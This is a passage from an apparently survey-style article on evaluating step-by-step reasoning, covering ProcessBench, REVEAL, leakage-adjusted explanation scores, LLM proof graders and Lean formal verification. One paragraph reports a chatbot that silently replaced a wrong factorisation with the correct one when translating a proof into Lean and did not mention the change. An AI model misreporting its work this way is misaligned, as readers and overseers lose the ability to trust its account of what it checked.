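An average is a poor choice because most steps in a bad argument can be fine. Experts who reviewed students' proofs for *LeanSide* (2026) found that an incorrect proof often had only one or a few wrong steps. The product falls with length even when nothing is wrong, so forty sound steps at 0.98 each multiply to 0.45. Shukla and colleagues propose mixing the minimum with the geometric mean, which corrects for length. With equal weights, the apple chain scores 0.25.

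### ProcessBench: find the first error

The main test of such checkers is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which consists of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families generated the solutions. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, a checker has to identify the earliest step with an error or mark every step as correct.

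In one problem, the task is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° equals cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then uses the false identity cos θ = cos (180° − θ), which is missing a minus sign, and gets 28 instead of 152. Everything after the false identity follows from it, so the expert label marks the step that introduces it.

Zheng and colleagues label only the first error in a solution because it is debatable whether the steps after it are correct. If a solution wrongly finds x = 2, a later line may apply the rules of algebra correctly to the wrong number. In the third step of the apple chain, for example, 46 − 6 does equal 40, but 40 is not the number of apples left. Errors can be mathematical, logical or conceptual, and a missing condition or justification also counts if it affects the solution's validity.

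People with doctoral-level training in mathematics did the labelling. Three of them judged each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined until three agreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed. Even these experts hesitated when they didn't know how to solve a problem, so the researchers showed them the reference solutions. The references helped the annotators understand, but nobody graded a solution by its resemblance to a reference.

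According to the labels, 521 (31%) of the benchmark's 1,700 solutions with correct final answers have an error in at least one step.

| Source of problems | Solutions with a correct answer | Of these, with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 51.8% |

These shares come from 2024 models, some of them small, and from a sample that the researchers balanced and filtered, so they are not estimates for current models. But they show why checking the final answer is a weak test of reasoning on hard problems. In a comparison of newer models, Pathak and colleagues found two that both solved 63.6% of a set of MATH problems, yet an LLM judge rated the reasoning in their most confident solutions 16.5 points apart out of 100.

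### How the benchmark scores a checker

ProcessBench computes one accuracy on flawed solutions, where the checker must name the right step, and another on correct solutions, where it must find no error. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{flawed}} \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{correct}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{flawed}} + \text{acc}_{\text{correct}}}$$

A checker with an accuracy of 0.60 on flawed solutions and 0.90 on correct ones scores 2 × 0.54 / 1.50, or 0.72. A checker that approves every solution scores 0, although the ordinary average of its two accuracies is 0.5. These are the first results, from December 2024, on a scale of 0 to 100.

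| Checker | Kind | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Critic | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Critic | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Reward model, human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Reward model, automatic labels | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |

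The two reasoning models, o1-mini and QwQ, scored highest, probably because they could work through each step before giving a verdict. Math-Shepherd scored near the bottom because of how its training steps were labeled. A model continued from each step many times, and the label depended on how often it reached the right answer. Since models often reach right answers through wrong steps, a wrong step can get a good label. Human labels avoid this problem, and the reward model trained on them did much better.

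Weak checkers miss errors more often than they raise false alarms. *GPRM* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B approved 90.5% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but located the error in only 28.2% of the flawed ones.

### Scores in 2026

The best score of 2026 is hard to identify because recent papers mostly compare their methods with older models. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), a survey from June, still lists o1-mini's original results, along with those of the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, whose four scores average 78.3. In September, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found a model from the same Qwen series strongest in its comparison and credited the large amount of step-level supervision behind it. None of these figures shows how well the strongest current models would do, though models that can prove famous conjectures can presumably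 also find simple errors such as a missing minus sign.

Scores also depend heavily on how precisely a checker must locate an error. *OPV* (2025) scored checkers under three rules for this, from strict to loose. On OlympiadBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B got an F1 of 71.7 under the strictest rule and 89.4 under the loosest. (This F1 combines precision and recall, so it isn't comparable with the table above.) Much of the apparent failure therefore came from locating the error rather than judging whether there was one.

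*Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 located only 4.8% of the errors in flawed GSM8K solutions. Its F1 was 9.2, compared with 79.2 for the older GPT-4o in the original ProcessBench study. GPT-5 is unlikely to be that bad at checking grade-school arithmetic. A guess at the cause is that ProcessBench numbers steps from 0, so a checker that counts from 1 would get almost every location wrong while still recognising correct solutions. Whatever the cause, the result is better evidence about the test's set-up than about the model.

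### Steps that rest on facts

In mathematics, a step usually fails because it doesn't follow, but in other subjects it may follow from something false. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, separated these two kinds of failure in a benchmark called REVEAL. Three language models wrote its 1,002 chains, which contain 3,360 steps, to answer questions about general knowledge, sport and rough quantities.

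Annotators first decided whether a step states a fact, draws an inference or does both. They checked factual steps against paragraphs from Wikipedia and inferences against the earlier steps. In one example, a chain gives Texas's population as 39.53 million and California's as 39.24 million, then concludes that Texas has more people. The conclusion counts as logically correct because it follows from the two figures, but the figure for Texas is wrong.

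In 77.3% of the chains, at least one step lacked full support from the evidence, while only 18.5% contained a logical error. An unsupported claim is not necessarily false, however, and the annotators saw at most three paragraphs per step. When the researchers examined 40 unsupported steps, they found that 19 were false and 21 were true. For most of the true ones, the paragraphs were relevant but the reader needed further knowledge, such as which teams play in Spain's La Liga. The accuracy of a fact checker is therefore limited by the evidence it finds.

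REVEAL also tests whether checking each step improves verdicts on whole chains. Each model judged chains in two ways, by giving a single verdict on the whole chain and by judging every step and rejecting the chain if any step failed. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect chains.

| Model | Single verdict | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2-L | 61.9 | 76.4 |
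| GPT-3 | 35.6 | 71.9 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 39.4 | 58.1 |
| Flan-UL2-20B | 41.5 | 54.4 |

Every model did better when it checked chains step by step, and GPT-3's score doubled. But this method rejects a chain for one bad step, so it rejects many chains, and about 80% of the chains in the dataset were incorrect. The gains came from those incorrect chains. On the correct ones, F1 stayed between 30 and 56 with both methods. The advantage might have been smaller, or absent, on a dataset of mostly correct chains.

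Checking the two kinds of step also required different skills. A small model trained on natural language inference was the best at deciding whether a paragraph supports a claim, with a macro-F1 of 88.4, and the worst at judging logic, with 47.3. Models wrote more unsupported facts than bad inferences, but the checkers had more trouble with the inferences. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research on process reward models still focuses on formal reasoning. It trains a checker to judge both logic and evidence for systems that look up documents as they reason.

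### Errors that a later step corrects

A first-error rule suits solutions that never revise earlier steps, but reasoning models often do revise them. If the apple chain continued "wait, 60 − 24 is 36" and finished with 6 apples per basket, the argument as a whole would be sound, but it would still fail under the minimum, the product and the first-error rule. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) treats every step after the first error as incorrect when it uses ProcessBench, and acknowledges that real reasoning may not work that way.

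Several groups have changed how they judge steps to allow for recovery from mistakes. The labelling guidelines of *VersaPRM* (2025) allow a step that corrects an earlier mistake to count as good. In *ExComm* (2026), a critic records both the step where an error appears and the step, if any, that repairs it. *GPRM* goes furthest and judges each step in light of the steps that follow, so a system that uses it to choose the next step during a search must first complete the whole solution for every candidate.

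How to score an error that the chain later corrects depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Someone deciding whether to trust the final answer can overlook it. But the error may confuse a student who reads the chain as an explanation, and a reward for the whole text, as in GRPO, would reinforce the error too.

### What counts as a step

Written reasoning has no fixed boundaries between steps. Some of the models in ProcessBench started a new paragraph for every small piece of algebra, while others put several deductions in one. Zheng and colleagues had a language model redraw the paragraph breaks in all the solutions. This changed the content of fewer than 0.5% of them, but the boundaries are still one model's choice. Longer steps make an error easier to locate, but its location is less informative. Splitting a step can also lower a score that multiplies the verifier's confidence in each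 step. If a verifier is 98% confident in a paragraph, and equally confident in each of its three sentences when they are scored separately, the product drops from 0.98 to 0.94 even though the argument hasn't changed.

People also disagree when they judge individual steps. Among the solutions kept in ProcessBench, the first three experts agreed on 95.9% of the correct GSM8K solutions but only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones. In REVEAL, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.49 for factual steps and 0.46 for logical ones, and Jacovi and colleagues set aside 18% of the chains as undecided. Disputes over facts were often about how much background knowledge a reader may add or what "partially" supported meant.

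This problem is worse in subjects without agreed rules. In law or medicine, a step may weigh one consideration against another, and two competent people can accept different conclusions from the same facts. Under the *VersaPRM* guidelines, labellers mark a step as bad if checking it would take extensive effort. This keeps labelling practical, but a checker trained on these labels learns to mark down valid steps that are hard to check.

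### Checkers with the same blind spots

A checker trained on much the same text as the writer may make the same mistakes. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 4% of the time, but if they miss exactly the same errors, both miss 20% of all errors. Shukla and colleagues therefore require a checker from a different model family, so DeepSeek checks Llama and Llama checks Mistral. They plan to measure how much this helps but have no results yet.

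The danger is greatest when a judge also supplies the training reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that the final evaluation is then circular if it uses the same judge family. *QED-Nano* (2026), which trains a small model to write proofs, runs a related risk. To choose a grader, it treats Gemini 3 Pro's grades as the truth for one of its two test sets. This isn't unreasonable, because the researchers had found those grades consistent with human judgment, but any error Gemini makes becomes part of the standard.

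Methods of checking steps can also disagree. Pathak and colleagues compared their LLM judge with a process reward model and found a correlation of only 0.15 over all solutions, though it rose to 0.78 among the solutions that the writing models were most confident in. At least one of the two methods must therefore be unreliable on the less confident solutions.

### Grading written proofs

A proof has no final number to check, so graders have to judge the argument itself. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compares LLM judges with experts on university-level proofs. Two experts graded each proof where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The experts were instructed to grade the soundness of the argument, not its similarity to a reference solution, so an unusual but complete proof got full marks.

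The LLM judges gave higher grades than the experts. Favouritism towards their own model family explains little of this, since the largest effect was only 0.033 after adjusting for the proof's quality and the judge's general strictness. Even without favouritism, the judges could share blind spots with the models they grade and overlook the kind of gap that every family tends to leave.

Repeated checks can make a lenient checker stricter. The pipeline in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight verdicts are favourable. If a single check misses a subtle flaw 70% of the time, eight independent checks all miss it only 6% of the time. However, the rule also rejects more sound proofs: if each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it rejects 34% of them. Repeated checks by one model are not independent, so both effects are probably smaller in practice.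 The pipeline reached an F1 of 82.1 on new proofs under a loose scoring rule, well ahead of GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" setting.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found the same trade-off between precision and recall. Requiring its judges to be unanimous made acceptances more reliable, while a majority vote recovered more of the good proofs. The best inexpensive open models agreed with the reference pass/fail grades as well as the leading commercial ones did, at 1 to 10% of the cost. The top-ranked model varied between samples and benchmarks, so a judge still needs to be tested on the proofs it will grade.

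### Formal proof as the limiting case

Step verification is strictest in formal proof, where a program checks every inference against the rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics. Lean is the best-known program of this kind in current AI work. It would reject 60 − 24 = 46 however the surrounding text was worded, and it needs no reference proof.

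For a new theorem, no reference proof exists. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from an n × n table of numbers by a formula much like that of the determinant. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the conjecture is that no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent with a number of operations polynomial in n. The two papers prove that the circuit size must be at least

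$$e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}} \quad \text{(Anthropic)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad e^{c(\log n)^{5/4}} \quad \text{(OpenAI)}$$

for some constant c > 0 in each case. A polynomial nᵏ equals e^(k log n), and both exponents eventually outgrow k log n for any fixed k, so either bound is enough. Both proofs come with Lean versions that certify them. A similarity score could only have compared the papers with each other, and would have treated the different bounds as a mismatch.

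Lean checks the formal statement it receives, and somebody still has to confirm that this is the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the program, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance:

$$\text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n \text{ with } n \ge 3: \quad a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

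In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample to the statement. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any proof of it. Subtler mismatches can go undetected. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" might assume so. For some theorems, the statement alone depends on thousands of lines of definitions.

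Checking that a formal theorem matches its English original again means comparing two texts, but a correct translation, unlike an explanation, has only one meaning to match. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) accepts a translation only if it compiles in Lean and two language models each rate its faithfulness to the original at least 9 out of 10. In a human audit, 67 of 70 accepted translations were faithful.

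A correct formal proof also doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original is 1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result.

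Bastounis and colleagues found milder differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the paper needs control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't certify the paper's argument line by line, not that the paper is wrong. This is an important limit for evaluating written reasoning, because people read the paper's text, which Lean hasn't checked.

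A formal check doesn't make a proof illuminating either. According to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean proof of the hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines, far more than anyone will read. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the argument and convinced himself.

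The written versions don't always help. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the difficulty of approximation, with a Lean certificate. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, as saying the proof "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". Gasarch (2026) reports in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that even experts found most of the released papers hard to read. His co-blogger Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one. The original Lean certificate doesn't cover the new version, so the steps in that version need checking like those of any other written proof.

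## Whether an explanation helps a model predict the answer

A valid argument can still be of no use to its readers. Researchers often measure usefulness as simulatability, with a second language model as the reader in place of a person:

$$S = \text{acc}(y \mid x, e) - \text{acc}(y \mid x)$$

where x is the question, e the explanation and y the answer the reader has to predict. If the reader gets 70 answers in 100 right without the explanations and 82 with them, S is 0.12. The formula doesn't compare the explanation with a reference, so two explanations that give different reasons can both score well.

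S measures how well the explanation conveys what the explained model will do if y is that model's answer, and how much the explanation helps solve the problem if y is the correct answer. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, used the correct answer. Human-written explanations raised their reader's accuracy by 7.77 points on e-SNLI and 21.26 points on the first version of CoS-E. Explanations by a model that answered and explained together lowered accuracy by 0.86 and 6.21 points, respectively. One of the researchers rated 60 examples from each of two datasets by hand, and the automatic score agreed with 82.5% of those ratings. The researchers considered BLEU a poor measure of explanations and chose not to report it.

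### Explanations that only state the answer

A reader who sees "The answer is 7" can predict 7 without learning why. Jiang, Lu and colleagues showed in *RORA* (2024) that this problem, called label leakage, can raise S more than a real explanation does. One question in StrategyQA asks whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, and the human-written explanation is that he is a person and people can ride horses. Explanations like this raised a reader's accuracy by 13.8 points, while the sentence "The answer is True" (or "False") alone raised it by 40.6 points.

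Researchers have proposed several ways to correct for leakage. All of these methods still use a model as the reader, but they define a leak differently.

### Averaging over leaking and non-leaking explanations

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, show the reader the explanation without the question. If it still predicts the answer, the explanation counts as leaking. Their score, LAS, is the average of the gains in the two groups:

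$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(S_{\text{leaking}} + S_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 0.25, while the other 20 lower it by 0.05. The model makes 20 more correct predictions in the first group and one fewer in the second, so S is 19/100, or 0.19. LAS averages the two groups' changes equally, so it is (0.25 − 0.05)/2, or 0.10.

Leaking explanations therefore count for half of the score however many there are, but within that half an empty restatement of the answer still gets full credit. The leakage test also doesn't distinguish between stating an answer and giving a complete reason for it. "Taking the 5 sold from the 12 apples" counts as a leak because a reader can work out 7 without seeing the question. Hase and colleagues accept that leaking isn't a fault in itself, and estimate that human-written explanations leak about 85% of the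 time on CoS-E and 97% on e-SNLI. Half of the human LAS score on e-SNLI's test set would then depend on only the 300 or so explanations that don't leak.

The paper is also one of the few to report both BLEU and a usefulness score. The table gives LAS in percentage points, with a T5 model as the reader.

| Source of explanations | LAS, e-SNLI | BLEU, e-SNLI | LAS, CoS-E | BLEU, CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
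| People | 4.31 | – | 14.73 | – |
| Model that explains every possible answer, then chooses | 6.74 | 20.94 | 10.32 | 7.14 |
| Model that explains first, then answers | 0.55 | 19.96 | 3.76 | 7.12 |
| Model that answers first, then explains | 4.34 | 19.41 | −1.31 | 5.43 |
| Model that answers and explains independently | −15.83 | 19.54 | −7.07 | 6.33 |

On e-SNLI, the four models' scores span no more than 1.6 points on BLEU but more than 22 on LAS. Hase and colleagues conclude that BLEU and LAS are not correlated. Their published averages support this better for e-SNLI than for CoS-E. Across all eight systems in the paper, including four trained to help the reader without leaking the answer, the correlation calculated from these averages is about 0.14 on e-SNLI and 0.61 on CoS-E. With only eight systems, the CoS-E correlation could be due to chance or reflect a real relationship.

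BLEU has a more basic problem when the explained model is wrong. If the correct answer is A and the model chooses B, an explanation that argues for A will tend to match the reference better than one that argues for B, even though it misleads anyone trying to predict the model's answer.

To check whether T5 was a fair substitute for a person, three of the researchers did its task themselves for 600 explanations. Their judgments of leakage correlated with T5's at 0.53, but the gains for individual explanations correlated at only 0.29. In 159 cases the explanation corrected T5's prediction, but in 104 of these it made no difference to the human, often because the human could predict the answer from the question alone. Crowdworkers' ratings were unrelated to LAS, and were higher for explanations that leaked the answer. The crowdworkers may have liked being told the answer, or good explanations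 may tend to make the answer obvious.

### Information beyond a vacuous sentence

*REV* takes a different approach and subtracts what an empty explanation would contribute. For each question, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), who introduced the score in *REV*, construct a vacuous sentence b that merely combines the question and the answer. For "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?", b is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They train two readers on human-written explanations. One, g′, sees only b, and the other, g, sees b and the explanation r:

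$$\text{REV} = \log g(y \mid r, b) - \log g'(y \mid b)$$

An explanation that raises the probability of the answer from 0.5 to 0.9 scores 0.59, and one that repeats b should score about zero. A negative score means that the explanation lowers the probability of the answer.

Chen and colleagues tested REV on ECQA, CoS-E, e-SNLI and QuaRTz, a dataset of questions about how one quantity affects another. On ECQA, vacuous sentences scored low on REV but high on LAS and S. Crowdworkers rated explanations from four sources for 230 ECQA questions, and REV gave the same ranking of the sources as their ratings. LAS and S reversed the order of the two sources that crowdworkers rated lowest.

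A test of REV, LAS and S on individual explanations used 250 that GPT-3 had written for an earlier study. In 80% of cases, a positive REV score agreed with people's judgment of whether the explanation supported the answer. But if people judged most of the explanations to be supportive, a score that was almost always positive would also agree with them often. LAS was zero for 56% of the explanations and S for 60%, which may only mean that the reader had already predicted the answer.

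REV scores depend heavily on the vacuous sentence b. Because g can't exceed 1, the score can't exceed −log g′(y | b), so if b alone gives the answer a probability of 0.95, even a perfect explanation scores at most 0.05. This may partly explain why human-written explanations averaged 0.79 on ECQA but only 0.08 on e-SNLI, where a vacuous sentence such as "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach" nearly states the label. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the difference to e-SNLI's templated phrasing, and both causes may contribute.

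REV also does not require an explanation to be true. Sentences from a knowledge base that mentioned the answer without explaining it scored 0.26 on average, compared with 1.14 for human-written explanations of the same questions, so REV usually rated them as poor. But for a question about where to put a car near your house, "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43, almost as much as the 0.48 for the human-written explanation.

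### A reader trained to ignore the leak

RORA tries to remove the leak from what the reader learns. The method has three stages:

1. A small model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and an attribution method finds the words it relies on most. A small model probably can't follow the reasoning, so these words are likely to be leaks.
2. A T5 model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, which creates extra training data in which the leak often points to the wrong answer.
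3. The reader trains on all versions, with a penalty for relying on patterns that hold in only some of them.

The score is the average of log p(y | x, r) − log p₀(y | x), where p is this reader's probability for the answer and p₀ is the probability given by a reader without explanations. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the other scores on human-written explanations and on deliberately empty ones. Each column has its own scale, so values can be compared only within a column.

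| Dataset and explanation | S | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, human-written | 0.138 | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| StrategyQA, human-written plus the answer | 0.406 | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| StrategyQA, vacuous sentence | 0.376 | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| StrategyQA, answer alone | 0.406 | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |
| ECQA, human-written | 0.425 | 0.365 | 0.284 | 1.30 |
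| ECQA, human-written plus the answer | 0.432 | 0.373 | 0.271 | 1.33 |
| ECQA, vacuous sentence | 0.402 | 0.425 | 0.013 | 0.325 |
| ECQA, answer alone | 0.432 | 0.506 | −0.010 | 0.025 |

Only RORA scores both kinds of human-written explanation clearly above both kinds of empty explanation on both datasets. LAS fails even where it is defined, and it is undefined when every explanation leaks the answer, because one of its two groups is then empty. REV works on ECQA but not on StrategyQA, where the vacuous sentence states that Chuck Norris could ride a horse but doesn't contain the word "True", so the bare answer gives REV's model new information. Restating the question also scored 0.436 on REV, because the model doesn't otherwise receive the question.

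RORA's agreement with human ratings is less impressive. Crowdworkers rated explanations by four language models for 229 StrategyQA questions, and RORA's correlation with the ratings of single explanations was 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. That is not far above the 0.293 BERTScore reached on explanations of images, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Plain S also ranked the four models in the same order as people did. Controlling for leakage therefore mattered much more for the artificial explanations than for ranking the models by the explanations they wrote.

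RORA's results also depend on its settings. With a different reader, the vacuous sentences scored close to zero only when the first stage flagged words aggressively, and too strong a penalty pushed every score towards zero. Anyone using RORA on a new dataset would need some explanations known to be vacuous to choose these settings. The tests of REV and RORA compared them only with other reader-based scores, so they don't show whether either would beat BLEU or BERTScore on the same explanations.

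### Conflicting tests of the metrics

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, propose three requirements for scores of this kind:

- An explanation that consists only of the model's answer should get the highest score.
- The score should change when the explanation's meaning changes, but not when only its wording does.
- The score should not depend on how often the explained model is right.

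Chan and colleagues require an explanation that only states the answer to score high, whereas RORA requires it to score close to zero. They treat the scores as measures of consistency between explanation and answer, and an answer is fully consistent with itself. Their requirement is a reasonable check that a model uses the explanation it is given, but it can't identify good explanations. They acknowledge that a bare answer contains very little information about anyone's reasoning, and conclude that evaluation should move beyond such scores.

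The results also show how a reader's prior knowledge distorts the measurement. On e-SNLI, giving the answer to a pretrained reader raised its accuracy by only 9.1 points, compared with 54.8 points for a reader trained from scratch. The pretrained reader could already predict most answers, and S cannot exceed the share the reader gets wrong on its own.

Chan and colleagues therefore favour readers without pretraining. However, these readers lack the background knowledge that a good explanation may leave unstated. On CoS-E, a reader without pretraining also responded much less to changes in meaning than a pretrained reader trained on the correct answers.

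### Readers that already know the answer

Newer language models make the problem of prior knowledge worse. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* by Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), language models with 8 to 15 billion parameters predicted how a classifier would label texts such as film reviews and professional biographies. Some first received examples of the classifier's predictions with explanations (concepts, highlighted words or written reasons), while others received only the class names.

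The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a reader that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Readers that saw only the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, which means they shared more than 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Explanations added only small gains for three of the four readers, and the content of the explanations sometimes made no difference. For example, in a task that involved separating dentists from physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist class with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth" and another with "Scholarship" and "Professor", but both led to a score of 0.712.

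Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" prevents readers from using what they already know, but it brings back leakage, and the best explanations then just gave the hidden name, such as "surgeon". Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a baseline, using several readers, and choosing tasks the readers can't easily solve. They didn't test larger models or let the readers reason before answering.

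Explanations can still help a capable reader. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested GPT-5-mini as the reader on changed questions. They found gains of 18 to 24 points from step-by-step reasoning, but only 3 to 4 from explanations written after the answer.

How much an explanation helps depends on the model reading it. In *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) gave reasoning written by four models to seven others. On GSM8K, the share of wrong answers that correct reasoning repaired ranged from 49% to 99% across readers, but only from 67% to 73% across writers. Rankings of the writers by how much their reasoning helped also varied widely between readers, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.13.

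Some of these repairs may have little to do with reasoning. Gemma3-12B changed 95% of its wrong answers to right ones on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. But it had answered only 50 of 757 questions correctly on its own, far fewer than the quarter expected from guessing, so its original failures were probably formatting errors.

One simple way to test whether a long chain of reasoning helps only by leaking the answer is to cut it off before the answer appears. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models increasingly long parts of a stronger model's reasoning on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. When the weaker models had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only once the chain had stated the answer. When they could continue reasoning, about 88% came before the chain stated it. Unfinished reasoning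 therefore seems useful to a model that can build on it, though the weaker models could also solve between 16% and 46% of the problems without help.

### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

If explanations are scored by how well they help a reader predict the model's own answer, an explanation can score well by making a mistake predictable. "12 apples less the 5 sold leaves 8" is invalid, but it helps a reader predict that the model will answer 8. Its high score is appropriate if the aim is to anticipate the model, but not if the score is meant to measure good reasoning.

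REV has the same property. Chen and colleagues applied it to reasoning by two language models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, which answered 77% and 59% of common-sense questions correctly. LaMDA's reasoning scored slightly higher on average, at 0.99 against 0.92 for GPT-3, and each model's scores were similar for right and wrong answers. In another test, the researchers disturbed a model's input until it made mistakes. Asked what is likely to happen after a day of housework, the model answered "get tired" with the original input, and its explanation scored 1.36. With the disturbed input, it answered "backache", which it explained as being "unable to move backwards or forwards in a straight line", and that explanation scored 1.33.

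Using the correct answer as y penalises such explanations when they mislead the reader. Aggarwal and colleagues measured how often that happens by having each writer insert a fatal error into its own reasoning. Averaged over all pairs of writers and readers, the flawed versions turned 28% to 49% of a reader's correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the benchmark. On GSM8K, the rate was 77% when Phi4-Reasoning wrote the reasoning and 15% when DeepSeek-R1 did. Annotators found about a quarter of the flawed versions incoherent, so some readers may have been confused rather than persuaded.

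## Whether reasoning helps people and predicts the model's behaviour

A language model is only a substitute for a human reader. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested people directly. Crowdworkers answered a question, read a model's explanation and then answered again. The questions came from StrategyQA and OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Joshi and colleagues chose these datasets because people don't already outperform models on them, so they could learn from an explanation. Five people answered each question, and the majority's answer counted.

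GPT-3 and two versions of T5 wrote the explanations. The table combines the results for all three.

| Category | First answer | Second answer | StrategyQA (%) | OpenBookQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | Wrong | Right | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| Not useful | Right or wrong | Wrong | 35.0 | 54.9 |
| Unsure | Right | Right | 47.2 | 29.9 |

GPT-3 did best on StrategyQA, where 20.3% of its explanations were useful. T5-Large answered more questions correctly than GPT-3, but only 15.1% of its explanations were useful.

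The low figures partly reflect the definition, since an explanation can't count as useful if people already knew the answer. After reading the explanations, people correctly answered at least 34% of the StrategyQA questions they had first got wrong, and 22% of the OpenBookQA ones. But StrategyQA's answers are yes or no, so anyone who changes a wrong answer gets it right, and some people may have changed theirs for reasons other than the explanation.

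Useful explanations weren't always true. One question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. The explanation was that the movement began in the late 1600s and Capone was born in 1888. The movement actually began in the early twentieth century, but the false date still led readers to the right answer.

### BERTScore and usefulness to people

Joshi and colleagues also compared each explanation with its reference using BERTScore, and checked whether the scores differed between the three categories. They used the correlation ratio:

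$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_c n_c(\bar{s}_c - \bar{s})^2}{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}}$$

Here sᵢ is the BERTScore of explanation i, s̄ is the overall average, and s̄_c is the average of the n_c explanations in category c. The ratio is 0 if all three categories have the same average and 1 if the category fully determines the score. It was 0.041 on StrategyQA and 0.055 on OpenBookQA, so the categories accounted for about 0.2% and 0.3% of the variation in BERTScore. When each model was analysed separately, the ratio was at most 0.026, so part of the small association in the combined data may come from differences between the models.

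The categories depend on what readers knew beforehand, so BERTScore might have predicted them poorly even if it were an excellent measure of quality. More specific human ratings of StrategyQA explanations, such as ratings of grammar, factual validity and new information, were also not enough to predict the categories, alone or in pairs.

People who read useful explanations also did better on related questions, such as a rephrased version or one that required similar reasoning. Joshi and colleagues built an automatic score, GEN-U, on this finding. One small T5 model answers the related questions without the explanation, and another answers them with it. Each question then gets a value:

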